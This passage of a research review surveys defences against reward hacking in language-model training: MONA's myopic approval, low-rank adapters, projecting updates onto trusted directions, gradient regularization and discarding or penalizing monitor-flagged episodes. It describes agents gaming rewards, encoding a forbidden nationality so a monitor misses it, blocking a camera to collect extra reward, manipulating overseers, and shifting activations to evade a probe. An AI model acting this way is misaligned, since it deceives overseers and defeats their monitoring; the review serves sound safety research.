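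The environment also contained a single-step exploit. At the second step, the agent could write a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer. The length penalty of 0.002 per character discouraged this, since ten special cases of 50 characters each would reduce the reward by 1.0, as much as passing every test earns. Lindner told Filan that the exploit still sometimes appeared, and more often under ordinary training than under MONA. So blocking the multi-step exploit did not make the agent use the single-step one more often, at least while a penalty discouraged it.

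Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA leaves such exploits in place but argue that the tradeoff is still worthwhile. An agent has fewer ways to deceive an overseer in one step than in ten, and it cannot use early steps to reach a situation that no human understands. The designer can also choose steps small enough to limit the damage from any one of them. This practical argument does not help when a single step is already harmful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually optimizes single responses, so Lindner describes it as more or less MONA already, yet it still produces sycophancy.

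### Loan decisions and a forbidden attribute

The second experiment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent read an invented loan application and wrote a summary of it. The monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality or hint at it. The agent then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. It received +1 if its decision matched the label in the data and −1 otherwise.

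Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicted the label perfectly, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that relied on income and expenses would average a score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A much higher score would be evidence that it was using nationality.

Across five seeds, ordinarily trained agents scored far above this level, and MONA agents scored close to it. The monitor's average penalties were below 0.002 in both cases, on a scale that runs to 1. To confirm the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same, including the label. The MONA agents' scores barely changed, but the ordinarily trained agents' scores fell sharply, which showed that they had learned to convey the forbidden attribute in a form that the monitor missed.

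In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained agent still used nationality without mentioning it, so the penalty did not teach it to conceal the information. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that this tendency shaped what it learned. Removing the penalty would probably not have made the agent's summaries more candid.

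MONA performed well here partly because the task was easy. The agent received no reward for writing an informative summary, but each application contained only five to ten relevant facts, as Lindner pointed out to Filan, and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. Lindner expected that performance would drop with longer applications and shorter summaries unless the overseer also rewarded completeness. Filan suggested that a summary might also contain accidental traces of nationality, which MONA would still reward the decision step for using. Lindner guessed that this didn't happen because the training was too weak or the model not capable enough, and thought that harder optimization might cause it.

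Farquhar and colleagues designed these environments so that agents given ordinary training would exploit them, since otherwise MONA would have nothing to prevent. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents explored arrangements of this kind but never settled on one, and they ended up bidding much as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues report this result as inconclusive and attribute it to the complicated learning setup.

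### A camera that the agent can block

Both language-model tasks last two steps. To study longer exploits, Farquhar and colleagues used a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time, with episodes of up to 50 steps. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. The proxy reward gives 1 for every box in the hole and subtracts 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can get the reward for both boxes if it first blocks the camera's view with one of them, then pushes both into the hole.

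To create the approval reward, Farquhar and colleagues trained a reference policy on the true reward, so that it pushed in only one box. The approval for each position was this policy's expected reward from there. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval because it does not help a policy that pushes in only one box.

They also tested a variant between MONA and ordinary training, called M-step myopia. The agent maximizes the discounted instantaneous rewards of the present step and the next M steps, plus an approval reward for what comes after. With M = 0 this is MONA, and with M as long as the episode it is ordinary training. (The horizons that Farquhar and colleagues give for the gridworld include the present step, so their horizon of 1 corresponds to M = 0.)

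With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the reward was near and eventually from all of them. The range of safe horizons depends on how many steps separate the preparation for an exploit from its reward. When blocking the camera required two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons remained safe. Outside a gridworld, a designer will rarely know how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

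Adding random noise to the approval made the most short-sighted agents less competent. A longer horizon compensated for the noise, and even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough to complete the task but too short for the exploit. Lindner recalled a safe range of roughly five to 15 steps in one such case and told Filan that noise had done less harm than expected. Using no approval at all can be safer than using very noisy approval. Without approval, the agent exploited the camera less, though it needed a longer horizon to complete the task.

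Random noise is a mild test because it does not systematically favour preparation for an exploit. Lindner agreed that a consistent bias could do more damage. It is not known whether real overseers have such a bias.

MONA might have worked only by keeping the agent from discovering the exploit. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as it needed to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. They show the best of three runs and report that the other two were similar. Since the agent already knew the exploit, MONA must have removed it by changing the agent's incentives.

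A longer horizon does not always raise the proxy return, which is one reason stronger guarantees are hard to prove. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that considers only the first reward takes the first path and ends with 91. One that considers two rewards compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. One that considers all three takes the first path again. A short-sighted agent can also take the first step of a long exploit because that step happens to be rewarded, and it may then be close enough to the large reward to complete the exploit. A horizon of M steps therefore does not rule out every exploit longer than M steps. Lindner told Filan that the team never found satisfactory assumptions that would yield a strong guarantee.

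### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer has to forecast how useful an action will be. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced this forecast with a trial. They gave each summary to a frozen model, let that model decide on the loan, and used the reward for its decision as the approval for the summary. The agent being trained could no longer coordinate with a future version of itself, because the frozen model never changed.

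The exploit returned, with the agent learning to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide according to nationality. Changing the nationality in the application again changed the decisions. The agent can still adapt to a frozen component, even though the component no longer adapts to the agent. This result is consistent with the theorem, because the frozen model's decision now lies on a path from the summary to the approval, which gives the agent a control incentive over that decision. Any method that freezes part of a system, such as training an adapter on a frozen base model, allows this kind of influence if the reward depends on what the frozen part does.

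A related check suggests that ordinary training exploited the task in two stages. Farquhar and colleagues gave a frozen model the summaries written by ordinarily trained agents. Early in training, the frozen model's decisions earned nearly as much reward as the agent's own, so the agent was mostly writing summaries that could influence a model with no special training. Later, the agent's own decisions earned more, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate its two steps.

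How much approval depends on outcomes is therefore a central design choice. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct the approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | The agent learns only steps that the overseer could build on |
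| The overseer predicts the action's usefulness if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next | The agent can make a bad action look useful |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that an exploit produces it |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and the resulting reward becomes the approval | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
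| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any exploit that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer repeats the calculations of ordinary training | The method becomes ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they count the rewards in their two language-model experiments as examples of it. The frozen model failed in the way the fourth option predicts.

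The size of a step matters as much as the source of approval, because a large enough step can contain a whole exploit. In the interview with Filan, Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the model could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not undo. For example, a developer might let an agent work on a research task for an hour and then judge its approach, whereas ordinary training would let it work for a day and judge the result.

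### Can the overseer be misled?

In 2020, before MONA existed, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against myopic training, partly on mathematical grounds. Let A(s, a) be the approval for taking action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. An ordinary reward of A(s, a) − γ max A(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′, has the same optimal policies as short-sighted training on A. Short-sightedness therefore does not by itself rule out any behaviour. If the overseer accurately forecasts long-run proxy reward, an agent benefits from the same long-term plans under either method.

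Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the proxy reward that an optimal policy would go on to collect, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the proxy reward. They present the theorem as evidence that short-sighted training can produce capable agents. But in the camera gridworld, the optimal policy for the proxy reward blocks the camera, so approval based on perfect foresight of that reward would bring the exploit back. MONA's safety depends on an overseer who either does not foresee an exploit's payoff or recognizes the exploit and disapproves.

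Ngo's other main argument concerns manipulation. In Filan's retelling, an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time, and a person approves each paragraph after imagining how the book will continue. The book will turn into propaganda for AI. The person may approve the first paragraph because the imagined propaganda persuades them, or because they foresee only that the book will sell well. Training has then reinforced the opening of a long manipulative plan, even though it rewarded only one paragraph at a time.

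Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under MONA but thought training was unlikely to find it. In Lindner's view, the argument assumes a model that already plans far ahead and works against its overseer, whereas training moves in small steps from a model that does neither. Filan answered with a hypothetical case that needs no planning. An AI system that makes chemicals happens to produce one that is slightly intoxicating. The overseer foresees feeling good and giving it a high rating, so they approve it now, which encourages the system to make a slightly stronger version next time. Lindner did not dispute the logic but doubted that such cases are common.

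Filan and Lindner narrowed the danger down to cases where the overseer foresees a high score but not the bad means of reaching it. An overseer who does not see where an action leads will not approve it for its payoff, and one who sees the whole path will reject it. Lindner expected such partial foresight to be unusual when a person is imagining consequences, but agreed that a prediction market could have this problem, since traders need only forecast the score. Filan suggested another case, in which an agent delegates part of the task to a company or a computer program. The overseer can check that the delegate has the right objective without being able to foresee how it will pursue it.

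A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues raised a more everyday worry, that training would produce actions that impress the judges and accomplish nothing. Shah replied that an overseer might sometimes mistakenly approve when an agent booking a restaurant table clicks on the menu, but would see the history and be unlikely to repeat the mistake at the next step. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. Shah also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. This answer is reasonable for weak agents, whose mistakes are easy to see, but less reassuring for the strongly superhuman agents for which Farquhar and colleagues designed the method.

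Short-sighted training may also fail to produce a short-sighted system. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond its training episodes. He argues that this applies even to short episodes if they are meant to teach long-term optimization. MONA's approval reward is meant to do this. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their post, that training might select an agent that considers its own future and uses a single permitted step to commit its later selves to a plan. MONA's reward neither encourages nor prevents this.

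### Good strategies that nobody would approve

Excluding plans that the overseer can't understand also excludes brilliant ones. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, move 37 of the second game at first looked like a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have foreseen its value. That loss would not be justified in Go, where the rules define winning exactly and the reward has no flaw to exploit. When the reward is flawed, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy is a discovery or an exploit.

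The loss may be smaller than the example suggests. Filan, who follows computer Go, pointed out that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a top player might have given it some approval. Other moves that computers introduced make sense to people after about ten moves, in games that last around 200. Filan proposed testing this directly by training a Go program with approval from a good amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that player. Lindner liked the idea but had no plans to run the test.

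Farquhar and colleagues prove a lower bound on MONA's performance. If the approval for an action equals the proxy reward that an expert would collect after it, MONA's optimal policy collects at least as much proxy reward as the expert from every state. MONA chooses the best single step on the assumption that the expert will handle the rest, and doing this at every step never yields less than following the expert throughout. Imitating the expert would at best match the expert's reward. Because the bound applies to the proxy reward, some of the improvement could still come from single-step exploits. Lindner hopes that real overseers can do better still, because people often recognize a good research proposal that they could not have written.

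Ngo's remaining objection was that MONA makes overseers predict outcomes they could observe in ordinary training. Lindner agreed that producing the approval takes a lot of resources, probably more than the shorter horizon saves in computation. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose exploits people would fail to notice. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose exploits they thought developers could still detect and correct. In June 2025 Lindner said the team had hoped to produce realistic demonstrations but had not, partly because multi-step training of language models was so difficult when the project began.

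### Approval that a model has to learn

In the gridworld, the approval came from a policy trained on the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval learned from examples. Heath first confirmed the published contrast between ordinary training and MONA, using the data Farquhar and colleagues had released from the original runs rather than new training. Under ordinary training, the agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA with perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

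For the learned approval, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to an exploit. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The best resulting agent never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

Heath's pilots used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had a single seed. The best agent had trained for 1,536 steps. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of exploitation is weak evidence of safety. Longer training might have made the agent competent or brought the exploit back. The classifiers had also learned from moves labelled as part of an exploit, so these pilots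 could not test MONA's main intended benefit, stopping exploits that nobody has recognized.

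## Experiments that restrict which parameters change and in what direction

MONA depends on an overseer who can forecast whether a step will help. Restricting the parameters that a reward can change needs no forecast, and many developers already do it to save memory. The usual kind of adapter, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds a small trainable correction to each frozen weight matrix. If W is a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

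W + BA ,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. (Implementations also multiply BA by a constant.) The number r is the adapter's rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full training adjusts 16,777,216 numbers, a rank-8 adapter adjusts 65,536, and a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192. A low rank also narrows what the correction can do. It can respond to only r patterns in the layer's input and can push the layer's output in only r directions.

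### Adapters and drift

In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), Sun, Gupta and Iyyer used LoRA to run RLHF on a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their rank-8 adapters had about 0.2% as many parameters as the model. A panel of language models preferred the adapted model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model in 47.5% of comparisons when it was trained with the usual KL penalty, and in 48.2% when it was trained without one. Because developers had considered the penalty essential, Sun and colleagues suggested that the adapter itself restrained the policy. They lacked the resources to train the full model without a penalty, and they called that missing comparison critical.

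Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, supplied a theoretical reason and a small version of the comparison. They prove that the KL divergence between the original policy and the adapted one is at most μe^μ, up to higher-order terms, where

μ = √(rk) × (‖B₀‖ ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ ‖ΔB‖).

Here A₀ and B₀ are the adapter's starting matrices, ΔA and ΔB are their changes during training, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If these norms stay the same, raising the rank from 4 to 64 quadruples μ.

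The proof covers a single-layer network that makes yes-or-no predictions, and it holds only while the policy stays near its starting point. It also assumes that both A₀ and B₀ are random, whereas standard LoRA starts with B at zero. In a deep network, the effects of small changes to early layers can grow in later ones. Rottman and colleagues therefore present the theorem as intuition and not as a guarantee for language models.

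Their experiments are consistent with the intuition. They trained three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on school maths problems for 300 steps, at ranks from 4 to 128. The KL divergence rose with rank, and was roughly ten times as large at ranks 64 and above as at ranks 16 and below. Accuracy hardly depended on whether they added a KL penalty. In one model they also compared a rank-16 adapter with full training. Without the penalty, the reward fell to zero under full training but stayed just under 4 with the adapter.

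That last result is more about stability than reward hacking, because a policy that hacks its reward earns a high reward. It also comes from a single run of each kind with fixed training settings. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full training. A rate that suits an adapter could therefore destabilize the full model.

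Even if small adapters limit how far a model drifts, they don't limit the direction, much like a KL penalty. The legal-questions run in *Better Call Reward* lost accuracy with hardly any drift.

### The capacity objection

A small adapter can block a shortcut only if the shortcut needs more capacity than the task. Experiments since 2025 cast doubt on this by showing how little capacity a task can need.

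Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of maths problems, choosing the best learning rate for each adapter size. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information a reward carries, roughly one bit per attempt, whereas supervised training provides information with every token. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters.

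*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) restricted training much further. It fixed a few directions taken from the model's existing weights, combined them with fixed random matrices, and trained only a short list of numbers shared by all layers. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on school maths problems, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training of 13 numbers reached only 83%. On six maths benchmarks, most of them harder, training 196 numbers kept 87% of the improvement from full training.

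Morris and colleagues suggest that 26 bytes may be enough because the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. The same reasoning applies to shortcuts, since a model that can already copy an answer from its prompt needs no new knowledge to copy more often. They did not test reward hacking, but they found that larger models need fewer trained parameters to approach their best performance. If this also holds for shortcuts, a fixed limit on adapter size restricts larger models less.

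These results come from mathematics, and some models and tasks need more trained parameters. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems before. In *ETR* (2026), a study of shorter reasoning, rank-16 adapters averaged 65.0% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for full training, although rank 32 closed the gap. *StAR* (2026), which trains models to find objects in images by reasoning about them, reports that a higher rank helped most on the harder cases. But a designer has no reason to use a small adapter on a task that needs a higher rank, because the adapter would limit how well the model learns the task and might still let it learn a simple shortcut.

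The best evidence for limiting adapter rank is a rank sweep in *Structure Over Scale* (2026). An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 79.3% on hard maths problems with a rank-1 adapter and 73.1% at rank 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. *Structure Over Scale* attributes the collapse to the extra freedom at high ranks, which lets training satisfy a pass-or-fail reward with degenerate solutions that bypass coherent reasoning. If that explanation is right, a low rank would protect against reward hacking.

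Unstable training could explain the collapse just as well as spare capacity does. Full training allows the most freedom, yet it showed the same problem in a milder form. The failed rank-128 adapter also spread its changes over fewer directions than the working rank-64 adapter, with an effective rank of 9.7 against 13.8, though each rank had only one run. When Thinking Machines trained a closely related Qwen model on problems from the same collection and tuned the learning rate for each size, adapters of different ranks and full training progressed almost identically.

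Adapters on a frozen model can learn to hack, as they did in every environment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), whose method relies on removing the responsible adapter afterwards. Limiting the number of trainable parameters therefore offers little protection unless the designer also controls what those parameters can express.

### Projecting updates onto trusted directions

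Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, try to learn from clean data which directions to allow. They build on *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that in ordinary reinforcement learning, keeping only the strongest direction of each parameter change recovers much of the reasoning ability gained in training. If learning without reward hacking mostly follows a few directions, a designer might find them first and then let the reward change parameters only along them.

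The method, here called trusted-direction projection, has four steps.

1. Train the model briefly on clean examples by supervised learning, and record the change ΔW in each weight matrix.

2. Apply singular value decomposition, which splits ΔW into a sum of simple parts, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … . Each part detects one pattern v in the layer's input and adds one pattern u to its output, and σ is its strength.

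3. Keep the K strongest output patterns and give each the weight αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K).

4. Start reinforcement learning on the flawed reward. Before each update, replace the gradient G of every weight matrix with UΛUᵀG, where the columns of U are the K trusted patterns and Λ is a diagonal matrix of their weights.

Suppose K is 2 and the clean examples gave strengths of 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A gradient has a component of 4 along each trusted direction and 10 along a third direction. Projection changes these components to 3, 1 and 0, removing the third direction from the update regardless of how much reward it would have earned.

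Deng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with 24,379 maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the proxy reward without solving the problem. They measured the true reward by evaluating the model with the loophole removed. They compared projection with ordinary reinforcement learning, gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization. The last two methods favour solutions where small parameter changes make little difference.

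| Method | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the model quickly found the loophole, and its proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. With projection, the model kept nearly all of its best true reward through two epochs. The difference is too large to dismiss as noise in an evaluation on 1,498 held-out problems.

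But the two-epoch results make ranks 5 and 10 look better than they are, because the exploit took hold at those ranks at about step 200. If the published batch size counts responses, as it usually does, an epoch takes about 95 steps, so the last column describes the model at about step 190, just before that happened. Only rank 1 avoided the hacked state for the full 400 steps. Higher ranks reached a slightly higher peak, so the designer has to choose between more protection and more room to learn.

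The experiment also leaves open why projection worked. Deng and colleagues did not compare against projection onto the same number of random directions, which would have tested whether the clean data mattered. The weights also shrink gradients because they add up to 1. With ten equally strong directions, each component would fall to a tenth of its size. Common optimizers cancel some of this shrinkage, but slower learning could still explain part of the delay.

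The method needs clean examples that cover the skills reinforcement learning is supposed to develop. A skill whose output patterns never appeared in the warm-up would be as hard to learn as an exploit. The filter of Opryshko and colleagues also needs data free of hacking. Deng and colleagues call their work a preliminary study, and it covers one model, one collection of problems and one kind of loophole. They did not measure whether any other exploit became more common, so the study cannot settle whether projection moves hacking from one exploit to another.

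### Do exploits need directions of their own?

Trusted-direction projection assumes that an exploit needs directions that honest learning doesn't. Suppose the gradient for an exploit has a cosine of c with its nearest match among the trusted directions, where 1 means the two directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. If we ignore the weights, projection leaves a fraction c of the gradient's length, and a small step along what remains raises the proxy reward c² times as fast as a step along the full gradient would. At c = 0.5, the exploit at first develops a quarter as fast. Only c = 0 stops it completely, so partial overlap would produce the kind of delay that Deng and colleagues saw at ranks 5 and 10.

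They do report some evidence of separate directions. In a clean run, the strongest direction of change at step 20 had an average cosine of about 0.8 with the strongest direction at step 80. In a run that learned to hack, the average was about 0.2 lower, at about 0.6, and in some layers the cosine fell below 0.1. The hacking run therefore moved further from its early direction than the clean run did, though its early and late directions still overlapped considerably. The comparison does not show whether the exploit required the new directions or whether they were merely the quickest way to reach it.

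*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) tests whether gradients can be used to distinguish the two kinds of behaviour. It computes the gradient that each response would produce in a rank-32 adapter and uses a compressed version of it to detect hacking. On logic problems, a basic version of this detector scored 73 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while an earlier detector scored about 60. So the gradient contains some information about whether a response is an exploit. This doesn't show that projection would work, because a detector can use a small difference between two largely overlapping directions, whereas projection needs the exploit to lie mostly outside the trusted ones.

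The restriction also applies only to a layer's output. Deng and colleagues leave the input patterns free, so an update can make a layer respond to anything in the prompt, including a loophole, as long as the response uses trusted output patterns. Even at rank 1, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix keeps 4,096 adjustable numbers. Copying an answer and working one out probably share some output patterns, since both end with the model writing an answer. The capacity objection therefore applies here too, although the rank-1 result suggests that good directions can greatly slow an exploit even when the update has ample capacity to learn it.

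Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied how exploits use shared parameters in a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every response. The model had 101,706 parameters and answered 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one planted wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied how many problems shared the same planted answer while keeping the number of accepted errors constant.

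When a planted answer earned reward on only one problem, training reduced the share of rewarded responses that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. When the same answer earned reward on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, with large differences between runs. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by 60 percentage points. This happens because every problem updates the same parameters, so rewarding the planted answer on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it on one makes it less likely on all of them. In a simplified version of the analysis, the planted answer becomes more likely when the fraction of problems on which it earns reward exceeds the model's overall pass rate. An answer rewarded on half the problems would become more likely at a pass rate of 40% and less likely at 90%.

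The gradients also differed in how much they aligned across problems. When the planted answer was the same on every problem, the directions that made it more likely had an average cosine of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for correct answers. This supports the idea that a widely useful exploit has a direction of its own. It also suggests that restricting rank without choosing the directions could be risky, because one direction could be enough for such an exploit on every problem, while the correct answers each need a different change. However, Li and colleagues did not test low-rank adapters, and a multiplication table may be a poor model for skills such as writing out a solution step by step, which could also share a direction across problems.

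They tested an extreme restriction on parameters by giving each problem its own copy of the model. With separate copies, the number of problems that shared the planted answer made almost no difference. When the answer worked everywhere, the copies reduced its share of rewarded responses by 9 percentage points and kept an accuracy of 95.9%, while the shared model did worse on both. But when each problem had its own planted answer, the shared model suppressed it more strongly than the copies did, because problems that rejected the answer helped to correct those that accepted it. Separating the parameters therefore protected against exploits that work on many problems but gave up some protection against those that work on few.

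### Two softer restrictions

A designer without clean examples can leave every direction open and make some updates less attractive. Gradient regularization, from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximizes

J − γ‖∇J‖² ,

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the parameters would greatly change the reward. To apply it, the algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, calculates the gradient again and uses the difference between the two. In one of their maths runs this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small beside the 7.4 seconds spent generating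 responses.

A sharp peak suggests hacking because answers of similar quality should get similar scores. Suppose a judge gives a wrong answer a high score because of an odd bracket. Removing the bracket barely changes the answer's quality but greatly lowers its score, so the judge must be wrong about at least one of the two versions. Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a proof in three steps. First, penalizing the gradient favours flat regions of the parameters. Second, in a flat region, the policy rarely produces pairs of similar actions with very different proxy rewards. Third, each such pair implies an error in the proxy, provided that the true reward changes gradually between similar actions.

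The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise. Language models choose discrete tokens, and it is unclear how to measure the distance between two responses. The last assumption can also fail in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

The experiments are nevertheless encouraging. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen models on school maths problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. Although the judge was given the correct answer, the unregularized policy learned to raise its score by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. Without regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's held-out accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. With a KL penalty it rose to 55.5%, and with gradient regularization to 67.8%. A 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 20.7% without regularization, 24.2% with a KL penalty and 41.0%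 with gradient regularization, averaged over three runs. It reached 56.2% with gradient regularization when a program checked its answers instead, so the method recovered only part of the accuracy lost by using the weak judge.

In the smaller model, the gradient grew as the hacking began, as the theory predicts. But in the loophole experiment of Deng and colleagues, gradient regularization only delayed the collapse, and the true reward fell to zero by the second epoch. Tuning may be one reason, since Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best regularization strength in their own experiments. Another may be a limitation they acknowledge: if an exploit is a flat peak, the penalty could even encourage it. They did not observe this, but a loophole that works on most prompts and does not depend on exact wording might be such a peak.

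The other soft restriction applies to the model's predictions on the prompt. A language model predicts the next token at every position, including those in the prompt, but reinforcement learning normally rewards only the response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a KL penalty on the predictions for the prompt tokens alone. Any parameter may change, but the penalty discourages changes that alter these predictions. The response carries no such penalty, so the policy can still move far from the reference model in what it writes.

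Across three tasks of different sizes, the hack rate stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. Accuracy on the true task matched or exceeded that of standard training, so the penalty probably did not work by suppressing learning. Two further experiments investigated why the penalty worked. The first steered the model by adding a chosen vector to its internal activations. Steering on the prompt gave better combinations of low hacking and high accuracy than steering on the response. The second swapped prompt activations between models, which could either transfer reward hacking to a model or reduce it.

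These results suggest that, in the tasks tested, a model that learned to hack had first learned to read the task differently. A designer can try to restrict that change without knowing the exploit or having clean demonstrations. But the penalty acts on predictions, and a network can in principle change its internal activations without changing what it predicts for the prompt. An exploit that develops entirely in the response, such as padding an answer or flattering the user, may not require a different reading of the prompt. To suppress it, the designer would have to restrict the response or keep the episodes that contain the exploit from changing the model.

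## Experiments that choose which episodes update which parameters

The simplest way to keep an episode from changing a model is to discard it when a monitor flags it. A developer can instead penalize flagged episodes by keeping them in the update with a lower reward. Experiments that compare the two methods therefore directly test restricting what the reward can act on against correcting the reward itself.

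Suppose a model writes four responses to one coding problem. Each response that passes the tests has a proxy reward of 1, and the penalty for a flagged response is also 1. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Response | No monitor | Flagged response discarded | Flagged response penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | +0.58 | +0.71 | +1.00 |
| Honest and wrong | −1.73 | −1.41 | −1.00 |
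| Hack that the monitor flags | +0.58 | no update | −1.00 |
| Hack that the monitor misses | +0.58 | +0.71 | +1.00 |

Only the penalty makes the flagged hack less likely. But the missed hack becomes more likely in every column, and the penalty reinforces it most.

### Monitors that make mistakes

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied both methods in a coding environment where Qwen3-4B, a small language model, could redefine the function that tested its program. The team's earlier experiments, which led to the workshop paper *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), had favoured penalties. Without a monitor, the trained model exploited the loophole in about 79% of its answers. With a monitor that labelled every response correctly, penalties reduced this to about zero and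 discarding to 0.9%.

Discarding every hack did not remove hacking completely, because the monitor flagged only wrong programs that passed by redefining the test. Correct programs that also redefined the test stayed in training, so the habit of redefining it survived and slowly became more common. Penalizing hacks also discouraged this habit.

Mistakes in the monitor widened the gap. Hacking rose above 20% in four of the runs that discarded flagged responses, and in one of an equal number of runs that penalized them. In one failed run, the monitor eventually discarded more than half of the responses, and the hacks it missed dominated the rest. At the same monitor accuracy, though, discarding damaged honest coding by about 2 percentage points less than penalizing did. Penalizing a wrongly flagged response also discourages whatever was good about it.

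Those comparisons used three runs per setting. The later experiments used ten, and penalties did much worse. One monitor was a large language model acting as a judge, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Most runs still learned to hack with penalties from either monitor. One likely reason for the difference is that the earlier probe was trained on examples of this exploit, while the later one was trained on other kinds of data.

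Under the probe penalty, the model first hacked in ways the probe had never detected. Later the model's activations also shifted, so the probe missed even more hacking. Discarding prevented the shift, but the probe still missed some hacking because of its original errors. With the judge, discarding did not help. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend discarding when the monitor is a probe, although it gave slightly worse results than a penalty in their test on short biographies.

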